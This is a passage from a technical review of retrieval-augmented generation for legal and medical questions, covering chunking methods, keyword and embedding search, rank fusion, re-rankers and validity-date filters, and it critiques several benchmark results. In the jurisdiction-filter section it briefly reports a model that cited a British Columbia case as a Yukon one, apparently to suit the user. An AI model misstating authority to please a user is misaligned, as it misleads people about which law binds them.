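The benchmark contains no statutes or court decisions. Every question names the one document that contains its answer. Many researchers use a smaller version with 776 questions and 72 documents.

The score compares characters. For the top *k* passages:

precision at *k* = (retrieved characters that are also marked) / (all retrieved characters)

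recall at *k* = (retrieved characters that are also marked) / (all marked characters)

One question is whether the licences in a contract between Cardlytics and Bank of America are transferable. The marked text is 632 characters long, running from character 44,579 to character 45,211. A splitter that cuts every 500 characters breaks it at 45,000. The passage before the cut contains 421 of the marked characters, so retrieving that passage alone gives 67% recall and 84% precision. Retrieving the next passage too raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 63%. Passages of 1,000 characters would also break the text at 45,000, and retrieving both would lower precision to 32%.

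Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested passages of 200, 500 and 800 characters on this benchmark, averaging over values of *k* from 1 to 64. Increasing the size from 200 to 500 characters raised recall from 23.4% to 41.8% and left precision at about 11%. Increasing it to 800 added only one point of recall and lowered precision to 7.8%. Some of the gain in recall is automatic, because the same number of larger passages contains more text, so the small gain from 500 to 800 is more informative. Reuter and colleagues chose 500 characters.

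A system can also avoid choosing between small and large passages by searching small ones and then giving the model the sentences around each match. Reuter and colleagues mention this technique, called "Small2Big", but did not test it. It seems well suited to faithful sourcing because the citation can still point to the small passage.

Some models now accept very long inputs, so another option is not to split documents at all. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro all 35 Thai laws in their collection at once, it did markedly worse than systems that retrieved passages. That was a 2024 model, so the result may not hold for models of late 2026.

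### The right clause from the wrong contract

Most non-disclosure agreements use nearly the same clauses, and the parties' names may appear only at the beginning. A passage from the middle refers to "the Recipient" without naming the parties. Once a splitter has separated it from the first page, the passage contains little that would match a search for a particular company's agreement.

Reuter and colleagues call the resulting error document-level retrieval mismatch. They define it as the share of the top *k* passages that do not come from the document containing the correct text:

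mismatch at *k* = (passages among the top *k* from any other document) / *k*

When a standard system searched a pool of 362 documents to answer questions about non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the passages it retrieved came from the wrong document. One question asked whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The top-ranked passage was the title of another company's agreement.

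If the model quotes a clause exactly but takes it from the wrong contract, a check for faithfulness would miss the error, just as it would miss a reliance on an overruled case.

Short documents can raise the mismatch rate when the system retrieves many passages. An average non-disclosure agreement in LegalBench-RAG yields about 22 passages of 500 characters. If the system retrieves 64, at least 42 must come from other documents, so even a perfect search would have a mismatch rate of about 66%. If it retrieves 16 or fewer, they could all come from the right agreement. Short documents therefore explain only part of a rate above 95%, but mismatch rates are comparable only for the same number of retrieved passages (*k*) and documents of similar length.

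Reuter and colleagues' remedy, summary-augmented chunking, puts the missing context back before indexing:

1. A language model (GPT-4o-mini in their tests) writes one summary of about 150 characters for each document, covering its main entities, purpose and legal topics. If the summary runs more than 20 characters over, the model tries again.
2. A recursive splitter cuts the document into passages of 500 characters, without overlap.
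3. The software puts the document's summary in front of each of its passages.
4. The software indexes each summary and passage together, as a single embedding.

The summary for Evelozcity names the company and describes an agreement to protect information shared at a meeting. Every passage now includes that name, and the same search ranked one of the two correct clauses first.

Across the benchmark, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch, and character precision and recall both rose. Averaged over all values of *k*, about 19% of passages still came from the wrong document. The test suits the method unusually well because every question names its document and the summaries tend to contain the same names. Summaries would probably help less with a question that names no document, such as how long a user has to sue a credit bureau.

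The researchers expected better results from summaries designed with legal experts. Two academic lawyers helped write instructions telling the model to pick out what distinguishes one agreement from another, such as the parties, the kind of confidential information, the duration and the governing law. These summaries described the contracts better but did not improve retrieval overall, and beat the generic ones only slightly and in a few settings. In the Evelozcity example, the system found the right agreement but retrieved its opening boilerplate, which was useless for the question.

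Reuter and colleagues suggest that dense legal detail may fit only narrow questions, or may overload a small embedding model. Their example also points to a simpler explanation. The longer expert summary listed "independent development" among the exclusions, and the software copied that summary onto every passage in the agreement. The same phrase in the question then matched every passage, so it no longer singled out the clause. A summary repeated throughout a document can help the search choose between documents, but it mostly adds noise when the search has to choose between passages in the same document.

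A follow-up, *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026), also found that adding names and context helps. It added the document's name and other details to each passage, along with a summary of the four neighbouring passages. That summary differs from one part of a document to the next, so it can also help with finding the right clause. With eight passages retrieved, document mismatch fell from 65.0% to 10.7% on merger agreements, from 50.7% to 33.8% on Australian court judgments, and from 23.6% to 14.1% on privacy policies. For the privacy policies, recall of the marked text did not improve at that setting, even though the system found the right document more often.

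### Keeping sections whole

StrucChunk, a method that Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026), in *StrucChunk*, published in October 2026, deals with a different error, in which the search finds the right document and the wrong provision. (They describe document-level retrieval mismatch as this second error, which is not what Reuter and colleagues measured.)

A parser first finds the sections of a document and their place in its hierarchy. The software then builds a text for each section, starting with a location line such as "[CrPC 1973 > Chapter XII > Section 167]" for a section of India's Code of Criminal Procedure. The section's title and full wording follow. If the section refers to others, the software appends 200-character summaries of up to three of them. It does this before indexing, so the embedding also reflects the cross-referenced law.

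The nominal limit is 512 tokens, but sections of up to 768 tokens stay whole. Longer sections go through a second splitter that cuts at paragraphs and sentences. The published procedure adds the location line before this second cut, so apparently only the first piece of a long section keeps it. An implementer would want to repeat the line on every piece.

The location line matters most where numbers repeat. In India's Code of Civil Procedure, "Rule 1" appears under 51 different Orders. Without the name of the Order, a passage that begins with "Rule 1" could belong to any of them.

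On the small version of LegalBench-RAG, StrucChunk with hybrid search reached a character recall at 8 of 48.18%, against 23.59% for recursive splitting with embedding search, but precision fell from 3.85% to 2.07%. Singh and colleagues accept the lower precision in order to give the model complete provisions, which is reasonable. However, most of the gain in recall seems to come from retrieving more text. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of retrieved text to marked text, and by that rough measure StrucChunk's eight passages contained nearly four times as much text as the baseline's eight. With 32 passages, the baseline retrieved about as much text and reached a recall of 43.55%, so StrucChunk's advantage at equal length is closer to five percentage points.

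The comparison with earlier work also favors Singh and colleagues. They call 26.30% the published state of the art, but Pipitone and Houir Alami report 34.51% for plain fixed-size splitting. Neither figure is a firm baseline. Pipitone and Houir Alami name recursive splitting as the best method in their text, but their tables show higher recall at 8 for fixed-size splitting. Two of the tables also contain almost identical numbers, even though only one is for a set-up with a re-ranker.

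Singh and colleagues tested statutes separately, with 501 questions on each of the two Indian codes. In this test, recall at 5 is the share of questions for which the top five passages include one from the right section.

| Splitting and search | Criminal procedure | Civil procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, embedding search | 0.521 | 0.120 |
| Recursive, hybrid search | 0.557 | 0.158 |
| StrucChunk, embedding search | 0.800 | 0.198 |
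| StrucChunk, hybrid search | 0.804 | 0.259 |

From these figures, they credit splitting with 88% of the total gain on the criminal code and 73% on the civil code, calculated by changing the splitting method while keeping hybrid search. With embedding search instead, the shares are about 99% and 56%. Splitting is the larger factor either way, though much less clearly on the civil code.

The size of the gains is uncertain. A retrieved passage counts as correct only if its section label matches, and recursive passages often straddle two sections, so the scoring may miss some that contain the answer. An AI system helped write the questions, and a single annotator checked the answers. A law graduate re-annotated a sample of 100, but the paper gives the rate of agreement as "X/100", a placeholder that was never filled in.

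The parser can fail as well. It left six sections of the criminal code out of the index, so no search could find them. Inconsistent formatting in the civil code disrupted parsing so badly that even StrucChunk missed the right section for about 74% of questions. Singh and colleagues also expect less benefit for court opinions, which lack regular section numbers, but have not tested any.

Tests on Thai law show more clearly which feature matters. On 3,730 questions from *NitiBench*, passages that followed section boundaries put the right section in the top five for 86.1% of questions. StrucChunk, with its location lines and cross-references, did so for 85.6%. It did slightly better on questions about sections with cross-references (83.2% against 81.3%) and slightly worse on the rest. Splitting at line breaks scored only 59.4%, but the test counted a passage only if it held a complete section.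 For 1,105 questions (29.6%), the right section was too long to fit in any passage, so line-break splitting failed automatically. On the other 2,625, it succeeded 84.5% of the time. A working system would keep the fragments and sometimes find a useful one, so the practical gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

### A clinical comparison

Medical instructions have a similar form to section 12. A surgeon may tell a patient to start rinsing the nose with saline once the splints are out, then say in the next sentence not to rinse during active bleeding. Splitting the document between these sentences leaves the first without its warning, which could harm a patient who follows it.

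Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, tested how splitting a document affects answers to medical questions. At the Mayo Clinic in Florida, they merged textbook chapters on nose surgery into one document and built four systems that differed only in how they split it. Each system retrieved the top five passages for each of 30 common questions about recovery and used Gemini 1.0 Pro to answer from them. Two doctors rated every answer as accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, and settled disagreements by discussion.

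The fixed-size baseline used passages of up to about 1,000 characters. The semantic version grouped sentences by shared vocabulary. The proposition version used a language model to break each sentence into single facts, then grouped these into passages. The team's own version, called adaptive, added sentences to a passage while their embeddings stayed similar, up to about 500 words, and put a short generated heading at the start.

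| Splitting method | Fully accurate answers | At least partly accurate | Retrieval precision | Retrieval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 4 of 30 (13%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Semantic | 9 of 30 (30%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Proposition-based | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive | 15 of 30 (50%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Precision and recall here count whole passages, not characters. The "87% accuracy" in the study's abstract includes answers that were only partly right.

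The accuracy gap between the adaptive and fixed-size versions is large, and it is the only statistically significant one (*p* = 0.001). Its cause is less clear. The headings may have helped, as the summaries did for contracts, but Gomez-Cabello and colleagues did not test the headings separately. They also describe the baseline once as recursive splitting by characters and once as fixed windows of tokens. The semantic version was an odd test of search because it divided the whole document into six groups and retrieved five passages for each question.

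The doctors judged accuracy against the textbooks that the systems searched, but did not check whether each statement followed from the retrieved passages. Gemini 1.0 Pro dates from 2023, and a stronger model might have made better use of poor passages.

### From better passages to better answers

The main evidence for both summary-augmented passages and StrucChunk covers only retrieval. Neither Reuter and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues had a model write answers, so their results cannot show whether better passages lead to fewer unsupported claims. A model may still misread a well-chosen passage, or answer correctly from a poorly divided one.

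Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested the answers, and found that splitting by section ranked the right section higher but made little difference to answer quality. They gave GPT-4o the top ten passages, split either at line breaks or by section, and had a second copy of GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference. Answers covered the reference equally well with section-based splitting (86.7 out of 100) and line-break splitting (86.6). With section-based splitting, answers contradicted the reference slightly more often, in 5.4% of cases against 5.0%, but citations improved a little, with an F1 score of 0.739 against 0.722. The researchers suspect that the model ignored the irrelevant text in the worse passages.

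This is weaker evidence against section-based splitting than it looks. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used only the 2,625 questions whose section fitted inside one of the simple splitter's passages. That excluded the long sections, which a simple splitter cuts apart and which benefit most from staying whole. Nobody has yet measured how often answers leave out a condition when a long section is split.

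The same team also tried to fill in missing cross-references after the search by adding every section that a retrieved section mentions. This made little difference on general questions. On 50 tax cases, it raised the share of relevant sections found from 49.9% to 60.2%, but contradictions also rose, from 46% to 52% of answers. That increase is only three answers, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that retrieving more of the relevant law was enough for GPT-4o to reason correctly about hard cases.

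Maniyar and colleagues report that the similarity of answers to reference answers rose slightly, from 0.848 to 0.866. They had also trained their very small, one-billion-parameter model to refuse when the passages were inadequate, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. The similarity score also does not measure whether the answers are faithful to their sources.

The most favourable result comes from Stankovic, who tested five splitting methods on 847 legal documents from the United Arab Emirates, using 312 questions written by legal experts. The automatic tool RAGAS scored faithfulness, and three people checked the citations in a sample of 100 answers.

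| Splitting method | Faithfulness | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Recursive | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Semantic | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Semantic, with a generated note on context | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Merged by topic across documents | 0.94 | 0.93 |

If these figures are reliable, splitting has a large effect on whether answers keep to their sources. But they come from a single study that does not name the model that wrote the answers, and RAGAS scores can differ noticeably from those of other tools. The questions were also harder than the Thai ones because four in five needed more than one document, and this may be why splitting mattered more.

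Stankovic's own method, which has the best result in the table, uses a language model to gather everything the collection contains on a topic and rewrite it as new text, which the system then splits and searches. This can bring together a rule on keeping financial records, a later amendment and an exception for UAE nationals, which no method that works within one document can do. But the passages no longer use the law's exact wording, so a quotation from one might appear nowhere in the statute. RAGAS compares the answer with the rewritten text, so an answer that repeats a mistake in the rewriting would pass as faithful. For legal work, a rewritten passage could help the search find the right provisions, as long as the system then gives the model the original text to quote and cite.

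## Searching, filtering and re-ranking

Once the documents are split into passages, the system has to find the right few among what may be millions. Each added search, filter or re-ranker can improve the selection or make it worse.

### Keyword search and exact names

The usual formula for keyword search is BM25 (BM stands for "best matching"), which dates from the 1990s. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, it adds up a score for every word *t* of the question that occurs in the passage:

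BM25(*q*, *p*) = Σ *w*(*t*) · *f* · (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ · (1 − *b* + *b* · *L* / *L*avg))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, *L* is the passage's length, and *L*avg is the average length in the collection. Engineers commonly set *k*₁ to 1.2 and *b* to 0.75. The weight *w*(*t*) depends on how rare the word is. If *n* of the *N* passages contain it:

*w*(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

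In a collection of 100,000 passages, "1681p" might occur in 20 and "date" in 30,000. Their weights are 8.5 and 1.2, so a match on the section number counts about seven times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and in a passage of average length, ten occurrences add less than twice as much as one. The term with *L* lowers the score of long passages, which are more likely to contain the query's words by chance.

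Section numbers and drug names need exact matching because one wrong character makes a different label. Embeddings distinguish such labels poorly because the model learns from the contexts in which words appear, and neighbouring sections or similar drugs appear in much the same contexts. A single character also has little effect on the embedding of a whole passage. BM25 treats "1681o" and "1681p" as unrelated strings. For the same reason, a search for "Neurontin", a brand name of gabapentin, won't match a passage that uses only the generic name unless the software adds synonyms.

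BM25 scores passages by the words they share with the question, but the passage containing the answer may share few of them. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such failures on Chinese business law, in a system that combined keyword search with embeddings. For one question, the search favoured passages that repeated the word "responsibility" and missed the clause with the answer. Another question was whether buying a drone triggers a duty to register it. The search returned passages about purchases, but the governing clause based the duty on ownership.

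### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can bridge such gaps, but how well depends heavily on the embedding model. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, deliberately avoiding the wording of the passages that answer them. Their company's model, Kanon 2 Embedder, retrieved the right passage for 86% of the questions, compared with 53% for Google's Gemini Embedding 001 and 52% for OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large. When GPT-5.2 wrote the answers, the passages supported 97% of them with Kanon 2 as the embedding model and 82% with Google's.

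That ranking did not hold for Canadian legal documents. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested 532 questions on a collection of 1,117 documents, mostly court decisions. Each question averaged about six relevant documents. With passages of up to 8,192 characters, Google's model found 41.3% of the relevant documents in its top ten results (recall at 10), compared with 35.2% for Kanon 2. A vendor's benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the documents a system will search.

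These recall figures are probably too low for every model, because many decisions can support a sound answer and the benchmark lists only some of them. When legal experts reviewed the results for 30 questions, they judged a fair number of unlisted decisions relevant, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

Wording still affects embedding search. In the Canadian test, plain embedding search ranked results better for questions phrased like a lawyer's than for those phrased like a lay person's. One remedy is to have a model draft an answer from the first results, add the draft to the search, and repeat. The draft tends to use the vocabulary of the decisions. Three rounds raised recall at 10 from 39.3% to 42.9% with the open model EmbeddingGemma, but only from 44.9% to 45.6% with the stronger Gemini Embedding 2. A mistaken draft could also pull in passages that agree with the mistake,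 a risk to source fidelity that recall does not measure.

### Merging two rankings

Hybrid search has to combine BM25 scores, which have no fixed maximum, with cosine similarities, which never exceed 1. Adding them directly would let one search drown out the other. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack and colleagues published in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only each passage's position in each list:

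RRF(*p*) = Σ 1 / (*c* + rank of *p* in the list)

The sum runs over the lists, and a passage that is missing from a list gets nothing for it. The constant *c* is usually 60, the value that Singh and colleagues used for StrucChunk. Suppose the two searches rank three passages for the credit-reporting deadline as follows:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
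| Section 1681p | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 | 0.0320 |
| The *Fletcher* footnote | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 | 0.0303 |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | 40 | 1 | 1/100 + 1/61 | 0.0264 |

The right statute, section 1681p, comes first even though neither search ranked it first. This happens because the constant *c* reduces the advantage of a top position. With *c* = 0, the scores would be 0.83, 1.08 and 1.03, and section 1681p would come last.

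The main alternative to reciprocal rank fusion is to rescale both sets of scores to a common range and take a weighted sum. This can work better, but it requires finding weights that suit the collection.

Both methods favor passages that rank high in both searches, but ranking high in both doesn't show that a passage has legal authority. *TRW v. Andrews*, outdated since the 2003 amendment, would probably rank high in both.

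### When hybrid search helps

Fusion helps only if both searches are reasonably good. In the Canadian test, with passages of up to 1,024 characters, keyword search had a recall at 10 of 11.3%. Embedding search with the open model Qwen3 reached 35.9%, and fusing the two lowered that to 29.9%. Reciprocal rank fusion gives both lists equal weight, so poor keyword results pushed some relevant passages out of the top 10.

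That result may not hold for a working legal tool. The questions described problems in everyday or professional language, and Zhao and colleagues had used a model to remove unsuitable ones, including those with references that hinted at the source document. Keyword search should do best on questions that contain a citation. Hybrid search helped StrucChunk with the Indian civil procedure code but made almost no difference with the criminal procedure code.

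The largest reported gain by far, and the hardest to believe, comes from *Ablating Retrieval Modules for Temporal Conflict Resolution in Legal RAG* by Asieiev, Bareikaitė and colleagues. They ran ten variants of one system on 200 questions about 555 European Union legal acts. Recall at 5, the share of questions for which the system retrieved the right act, rose from 1.0% with embedding search to 82.5% with hybrid search.

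The embedding search did no better than chance, since five acts drawn at random from 555 would include the right one 0.9% of the time. The embedding model was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, an ordinary commercial model that should do far better. Doubling the number of retrieved passages did not raise recall. The most likely explanation is a fault in the index or in the way the software matched passages to acts. If so, nearly all of the hybrid search's 82.5% came from its keyword half, and the figure is closer to a result for BM25 than for fusion.

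Citations improved much less than recall did. Hybrid search did not reduce the rate of ungrounded citations, apparently those to acts that the system had not retrieved, which was 13.5% with embedding search and 14.0% with hybrid search. It did give the model better acts to cite, and the number of answers whose citations were all current and all among the retrieved acts rose from 16 to 58 of the 200.

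### How a re-ranker works

Because the system computes a passage's embedding before any question arrives, the embedding cannot reflect how the passage bears on a particular question.

A re-ranker is typically a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage joined into a single text. Its attention operation relates every token of the question to every token of the passage. For the question "How long after I discover the violation can I sue?", the model can connect "discover" with "date of discovery" and distinguish a passage on when the time limit starts from one on what a successful plaintiff can recover. The two passages might have similar embeddings because both concern lawsuits over credit reports.

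Re-ranking takes longer as the number of candidates grows, because the re-ranker scores each one against the question, and longer passages take longer to score. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, measured about 80 milliseconds for 50 candidates with a small re-ranker on one graphics processor. At that rate, scoring a million passages would take about 27 minutes for each question.

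Small re-rankers often accept only about 512 tokens, so an exception near the end of a long section may have no effect on the score. *Segment First, Retrieve Better* (2025), a paper on searching for earlier court cases, describes a workaround that divides a long document into pieces, scores each piece, and takes a weighted average of the scores.

### A misread result on legal contracts

On LegalBench-RAG, Pipitone and Houir Alami report that their system with a re-ranker had a recall of 61.06% with 64 passages and 47.54% with 32. Singh and colleagues misread the difference as a drop in recall at 64 caused by adding a general-purpose re-ranker, and they cite it to support their decision to leave one out.

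A fair comparison keeps the number of passages the same. Both systems below used recursive splitting, and the re-ranker was a 2024 model from Cohere.

| Passages retrieved | Recall without re-ranker | Recall with re-ranker | Precision without re-ranker | Precision with re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26.30% | 24.34% | 4.36% | 5.02% |
| 32 | 49.71% | 47.54% | 2.15% | 2.68% |
| 64 | 62.22% | 61.06% | 1.45% | 1.81% |

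The re-ranker lowered recall by one or two points and raised precision, although Pipitone and Houir Alami write that both were highest without it. Dividing recall by precision suggests that the re-ranked passages contained about a fifth less text, which is possible because recursive splitting produces passages of unequal length. Finding almost as much of the marked text in a shorter prompt is a reasonable result.

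Pipitone and Houir Alami attribute the re-ranker's poor performance to the specialised language of legal documents, particularly merger agreements, but their figures show the opposite pattern. With the re-ranker, recall at 64 rose from 28.28% to 31.46% on merger agreements and fell from 84.19% to 79.61% on privacy policies, the plainest documents in the benchmark. Given the other errors in these tables, differences of a few points are weak evidence either way.

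### What separates good results from bad ones

In *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, Maharjan and Yadav (2026) tested re-ranking on ten questions about policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system retrieved ten passages, a re-ranker picked three, and Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the answer. Re-ranking raised average faithfulness by about 0.08, from 0.621 to 0.70. Four answers improved, three became worse and three stayed the same. The paper reports an average of 0.797 with re-ranking, but the ten individual scores average 0.70.

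All of that gain came from one question, about laws on reporting infectious diseases, where the score rose from 0 to 0.80. On the other nine, the average score was practically the same with and without the re-ranker. A re-ranker can evidently correct a search that returned the wrong passages, but ten questions are too few to show how often it does.

Elganayni and Saleh provide much better evidence, from 1,116 questions on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. They measured citation faithfulness, the share of sentences with citations that, according to an automatic judge, follow from the passages they cite. Their baseline gave the model the ten passages most similar to the question. A generic re-ranker that picked ten passages from a pool of 50 raised the score from 74.8% to 76.4% for Mistral-7B and from 72.8% to 74.3% for Llama-3-8B.

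They then trained the re-ranker to improve citation. They removed different combinations of passages from the prompt and estimated each passage's influence from the change in the probability of the model's answer. The re-ranker learned to predict that influence from the question and the passage alone. Citation faithfulness rose to 79.8% and 75.5%. On one question about disclosure of evidence under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, eight of the baseline's ten passages were about Article 10 and the media, and the model presented the wrong doctrine. The trained re-ranker corrected this.

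Influence is a questionable target for legal work, though, because a misleading passage can also influence the answer. Elganayni and Saleh report that the trained re-ranker moved the paragraphs that experts had cited from an average rank of 37 out of 50 to about 11. Yet Mistral's citations matched the experts' exact paragraphs only slightly better than before, with the F1 score rising from 8.9% to 9.4%. Agreement in meaning with the experts' citations improved more, by about six points for both models. The method seems to make citations more faithful and may bring them closer to the right authority, but nobody with legal training graded the answers.

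Domain fit explains some of the variation between studies, if it includes fit to the task as well as to the vocabulary. *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (2026) took a model already trained on Indian legal text and trained it further to match the facts of one case with the reasoning in another. The model beat BM25 on a test built from the same kind of pairs, but on its own it did not beat BM25 on the official task of finding relevant earlier cases. Combining the two scores helped, but the top ten results still contained only 429 of the 1,727 relevant cases.

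Passage size and the quality of the first search matter too. Zhao and colleagues applied the same legal re-ranker, Kanon 2 Reranker, to the results of several embedding models. To produce a top ten, the re-ranker chose from 40 candidates.

| Embedding model | Passage limit in characters | Recall at 10 without re-ranker | Recall at 10 with re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 35.9% | 36.3% |
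| Qwen3 | 8,192 | 39.3% | 41.7% |
| Kanon 2 | 1,024 | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Kanon 2 | 8,192 | 35.2% | 40.6% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 44.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 8,192 | 37.3% | 42.3% |

The gains were mostly larger for long passages, perhaps because a long passage mixes several subjects and its embedding blurs them. The re-ranker also improved the weak hybrid search described above from 29.9% to 36.4%, which undid the harm from fusion. It lowered recall only for the best first search in the table. When a search already ranks passages better than the re-ranker does, reordering its results makes the ranking worse.

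A re-ranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed, so the number of candidates limits what it can find. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Discipline Inspection QA* (2026) describes a system for long Chinese legal documents. Cutting its pool from 200 candidates to 50 lowered the overall score by 6.4 points out of 100, while doubling it to 400 added only 0.2. Removing the re-ranker lowered the score by 4.6 points, which is surprising because the re-ranker had been trained mainly on English web searches. A language model assigned these scores. For general-knowledge questions, *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) compared pools of 32, 64 and 128 candidates and found no single best size.

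Asieiev and colleagues found that adding a re-ranker to hybrid search helped little on EU law, reducing the share of failed answers from 73.5% to 72.0%. Many of the failures came from outdated passages, and scoring passages by relevance does not by itself place a current act above the one it replaced.

### Filters for status and date

A filter excludes documents based on recorded facts, such as their date, legal status or court, regardless of their similarity scores. Filtering works best before the search, because a system that retrieves five passages and then discards the outdated ones may have only one or two left.

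The EU law experiment shows that filtering can have both benefits and drawbacks. A retrieved act counts as outdated if it was no longer in force.

| Search | Recall at 5 | Outdated retrievals | Ungrounded citations | Answers with clean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.0% | 60.4% | 13.5% | 16 of 200 |
| Embedding, acts after 2010 only | 0.5% | 32.0% | 39.5% | 0 of 200 |
| Hybrid | 82.5% | 56.1% | 14.0% | 58 of 200 |
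| Hybrid, acts in force only | 43.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 107 of 200 |

Limiting hybrid search to acts in force removed every outdated retrieval and nearly doubled the number of answers with clean citations. It also cut recall almost in half, mostly because the test included questions about expired acts, which made up 229 of the 555 acts. If the questions had covered expired acts in proportion to their number, excluding those acts would by itself have lowered recall from 82.5% to about 48%.

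The two measures are biased in opposite directions. Recall falls when the filter blocks an expired act, even when a user would want the current law. The count of clean citations favours the filter because it includes only current citations, so a correct answer to a historical question would not count as clean if it cited the expired act that governed at the time. Neither number measures how many answers cited the law that applied.

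Filtering by publication date is a crude way to exclude outdated acts, because an act from 1995 may still be in force and one from 2015 may have expired. Limiting the search to acts published after 2010 still left 32% of retrievals outdated, and ungrounded citations almost tripled. The model may have named older acts from memory when the search no longer returned them, but the embedding search was broken, so this variant's results are hard to interpret.

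### The date that the question is about

A better filter compares each version's period of validity with the date that matters to the question. For a relevant date *d*, it keeps a passage only if:

start of validity ≤ *d* < end of validity

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tests whether retrieval finds the version of a law that applied at the relevant date, using 32,436 dated versions of articles in the French tax code. Ordinary retrieval over the current text found the applicable version for 0% of the questions, and the system cited a real but inapplicable version instead. This result follows largely from the test's design, because the current text did not contain the right answer for 208 of the 209 scored questions. The test therefore shows what happens when users ask about earlier or future law, but it does not measure how often they do.

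*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that a date filter largely solves the retrieval problem when the question states a date. The software extracted the date with simple text patterns and searched only the provisions valid on that day. This system beat all the baselines without retrieval, and removing the filter substantially reduced accuracy. Accuracy was slightly lower for questions that required several historical provisions together. A question such as "How long do I have to sue?" contains no date, so the software has to ask for one or state which date it assumed.

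One pair of dates per document may not be enough. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that a law can enter into force on one date and apply from another. The GDPR, for example, entered into force in May 2016 but applied only from May 2018, so a filter that used the first date would give a company the wrong rules for 2017.

A law's text and its interpretation can also change at different times. Nobody overruled *TRW*, so a search limited to decisions that are still good law could still return it. To detect this, the database would have to link the 2003 amendment to the decisions that interpreted the old section 1681p.

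Somebody also has to produce the dated versions, and having a language model do it by applying amendments to the old text is risky. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Prior and colleagues found that models reproduced the amended statute exactly in 50% of cases with one amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. Official consolidated versions are a safer source where they exist.

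### Filters for jurisdiction

Courts in one place may follow decisions from another without being bound by them, so a strict jurisdiction filter can remove useful law. In the Canadian benchmark, only about 0.4% of the 1,117 documents came from Yukon, so a filter that kept only those would leave four or five documents. A filter for a Yukon user would also need to keep the federal decisions, which made up 38% of the collection, and perhaps decisions from other provinces as persuasive authority.

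Keeping such decisions also creates a risk that the model will attribute them to the wrong court. In one answer that Zhao and colleagues examined, the model cited a case from the Supreme Court of British Columbia but attributed it to the Yukon courts, apparently to suit the user. The retrieved document named both the court and the province. This answer would pass a check that the case exists, and might pass a check of the legal rule it stated. Putting "British Columbia: not binding in Yukon" above the passage might help, but neither this study nor the EU experiment tested a jurisdiction filter or label.

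### Medical studies that disagree

Medical studies rarely have a clear end date to filter by, and a filter on publication year would remove sound older studies along with discredited ones.

In *When Evidence Contradicts*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system retrieves conflicting studies. They asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, such as how to use it and what side effects it has. For each question, they gathered up to 20 abstracts from PubMed, the US database of medical literature, from as many years as possible.

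To find contradictions, their software paired similar sentences from two abstracts and had a medical inference model estimate the probability that one contradicted the other. The two abstracts' contradiction score was the highest probability for any pair of sentences. Five language models then answered each question from five abstracts, which were either the most similar to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory. The researchers compared each answer with the regulator's official leaflet for patients.

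Word overlap with the leaflet was lower for every model when the abstracts contradicted each other. Javadi and colleagues report an average fall of 18.2% from the most similar set to the most contradictory one, but their detailed results give about 12%. Mixtral-8x7B had the largest fall, about 20%.

Contradiction explains only a small part of this drop. Overlap also fell by about 9% with the *least* contradictory abstracts, so most of the drop came from using abstracts that matched the question less well. The most contradictory set lowered overlap by only another 3.5% or so. The "most similar" abstracts also tended to be newer, because the ranking formula gave newer abstracts a higher score. The experiment did not compare old and new abstracts directly, so it cannot show how much outdated evidence hurts.

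Word overlap is also a weak measure of safety. A correct answer can use different words from the leaflet, and an answer that copies nearly all of the leaflet's words can still change the dose. The method for detecting contradictions may also flag two studies that reached different results because they treated different patients. The experiment does support ranking sources. A question about how to take a medicine should go to the current label first, and to individual studies only if the label does not answer it.

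*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes other work from 2026 in which outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models. This is a reason to include each passage's validity dates in the prompt, especially when the system must deliberately retrieve an old guideline for a court case about past treatment.

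## Low temperature and other ways to constrain the wording

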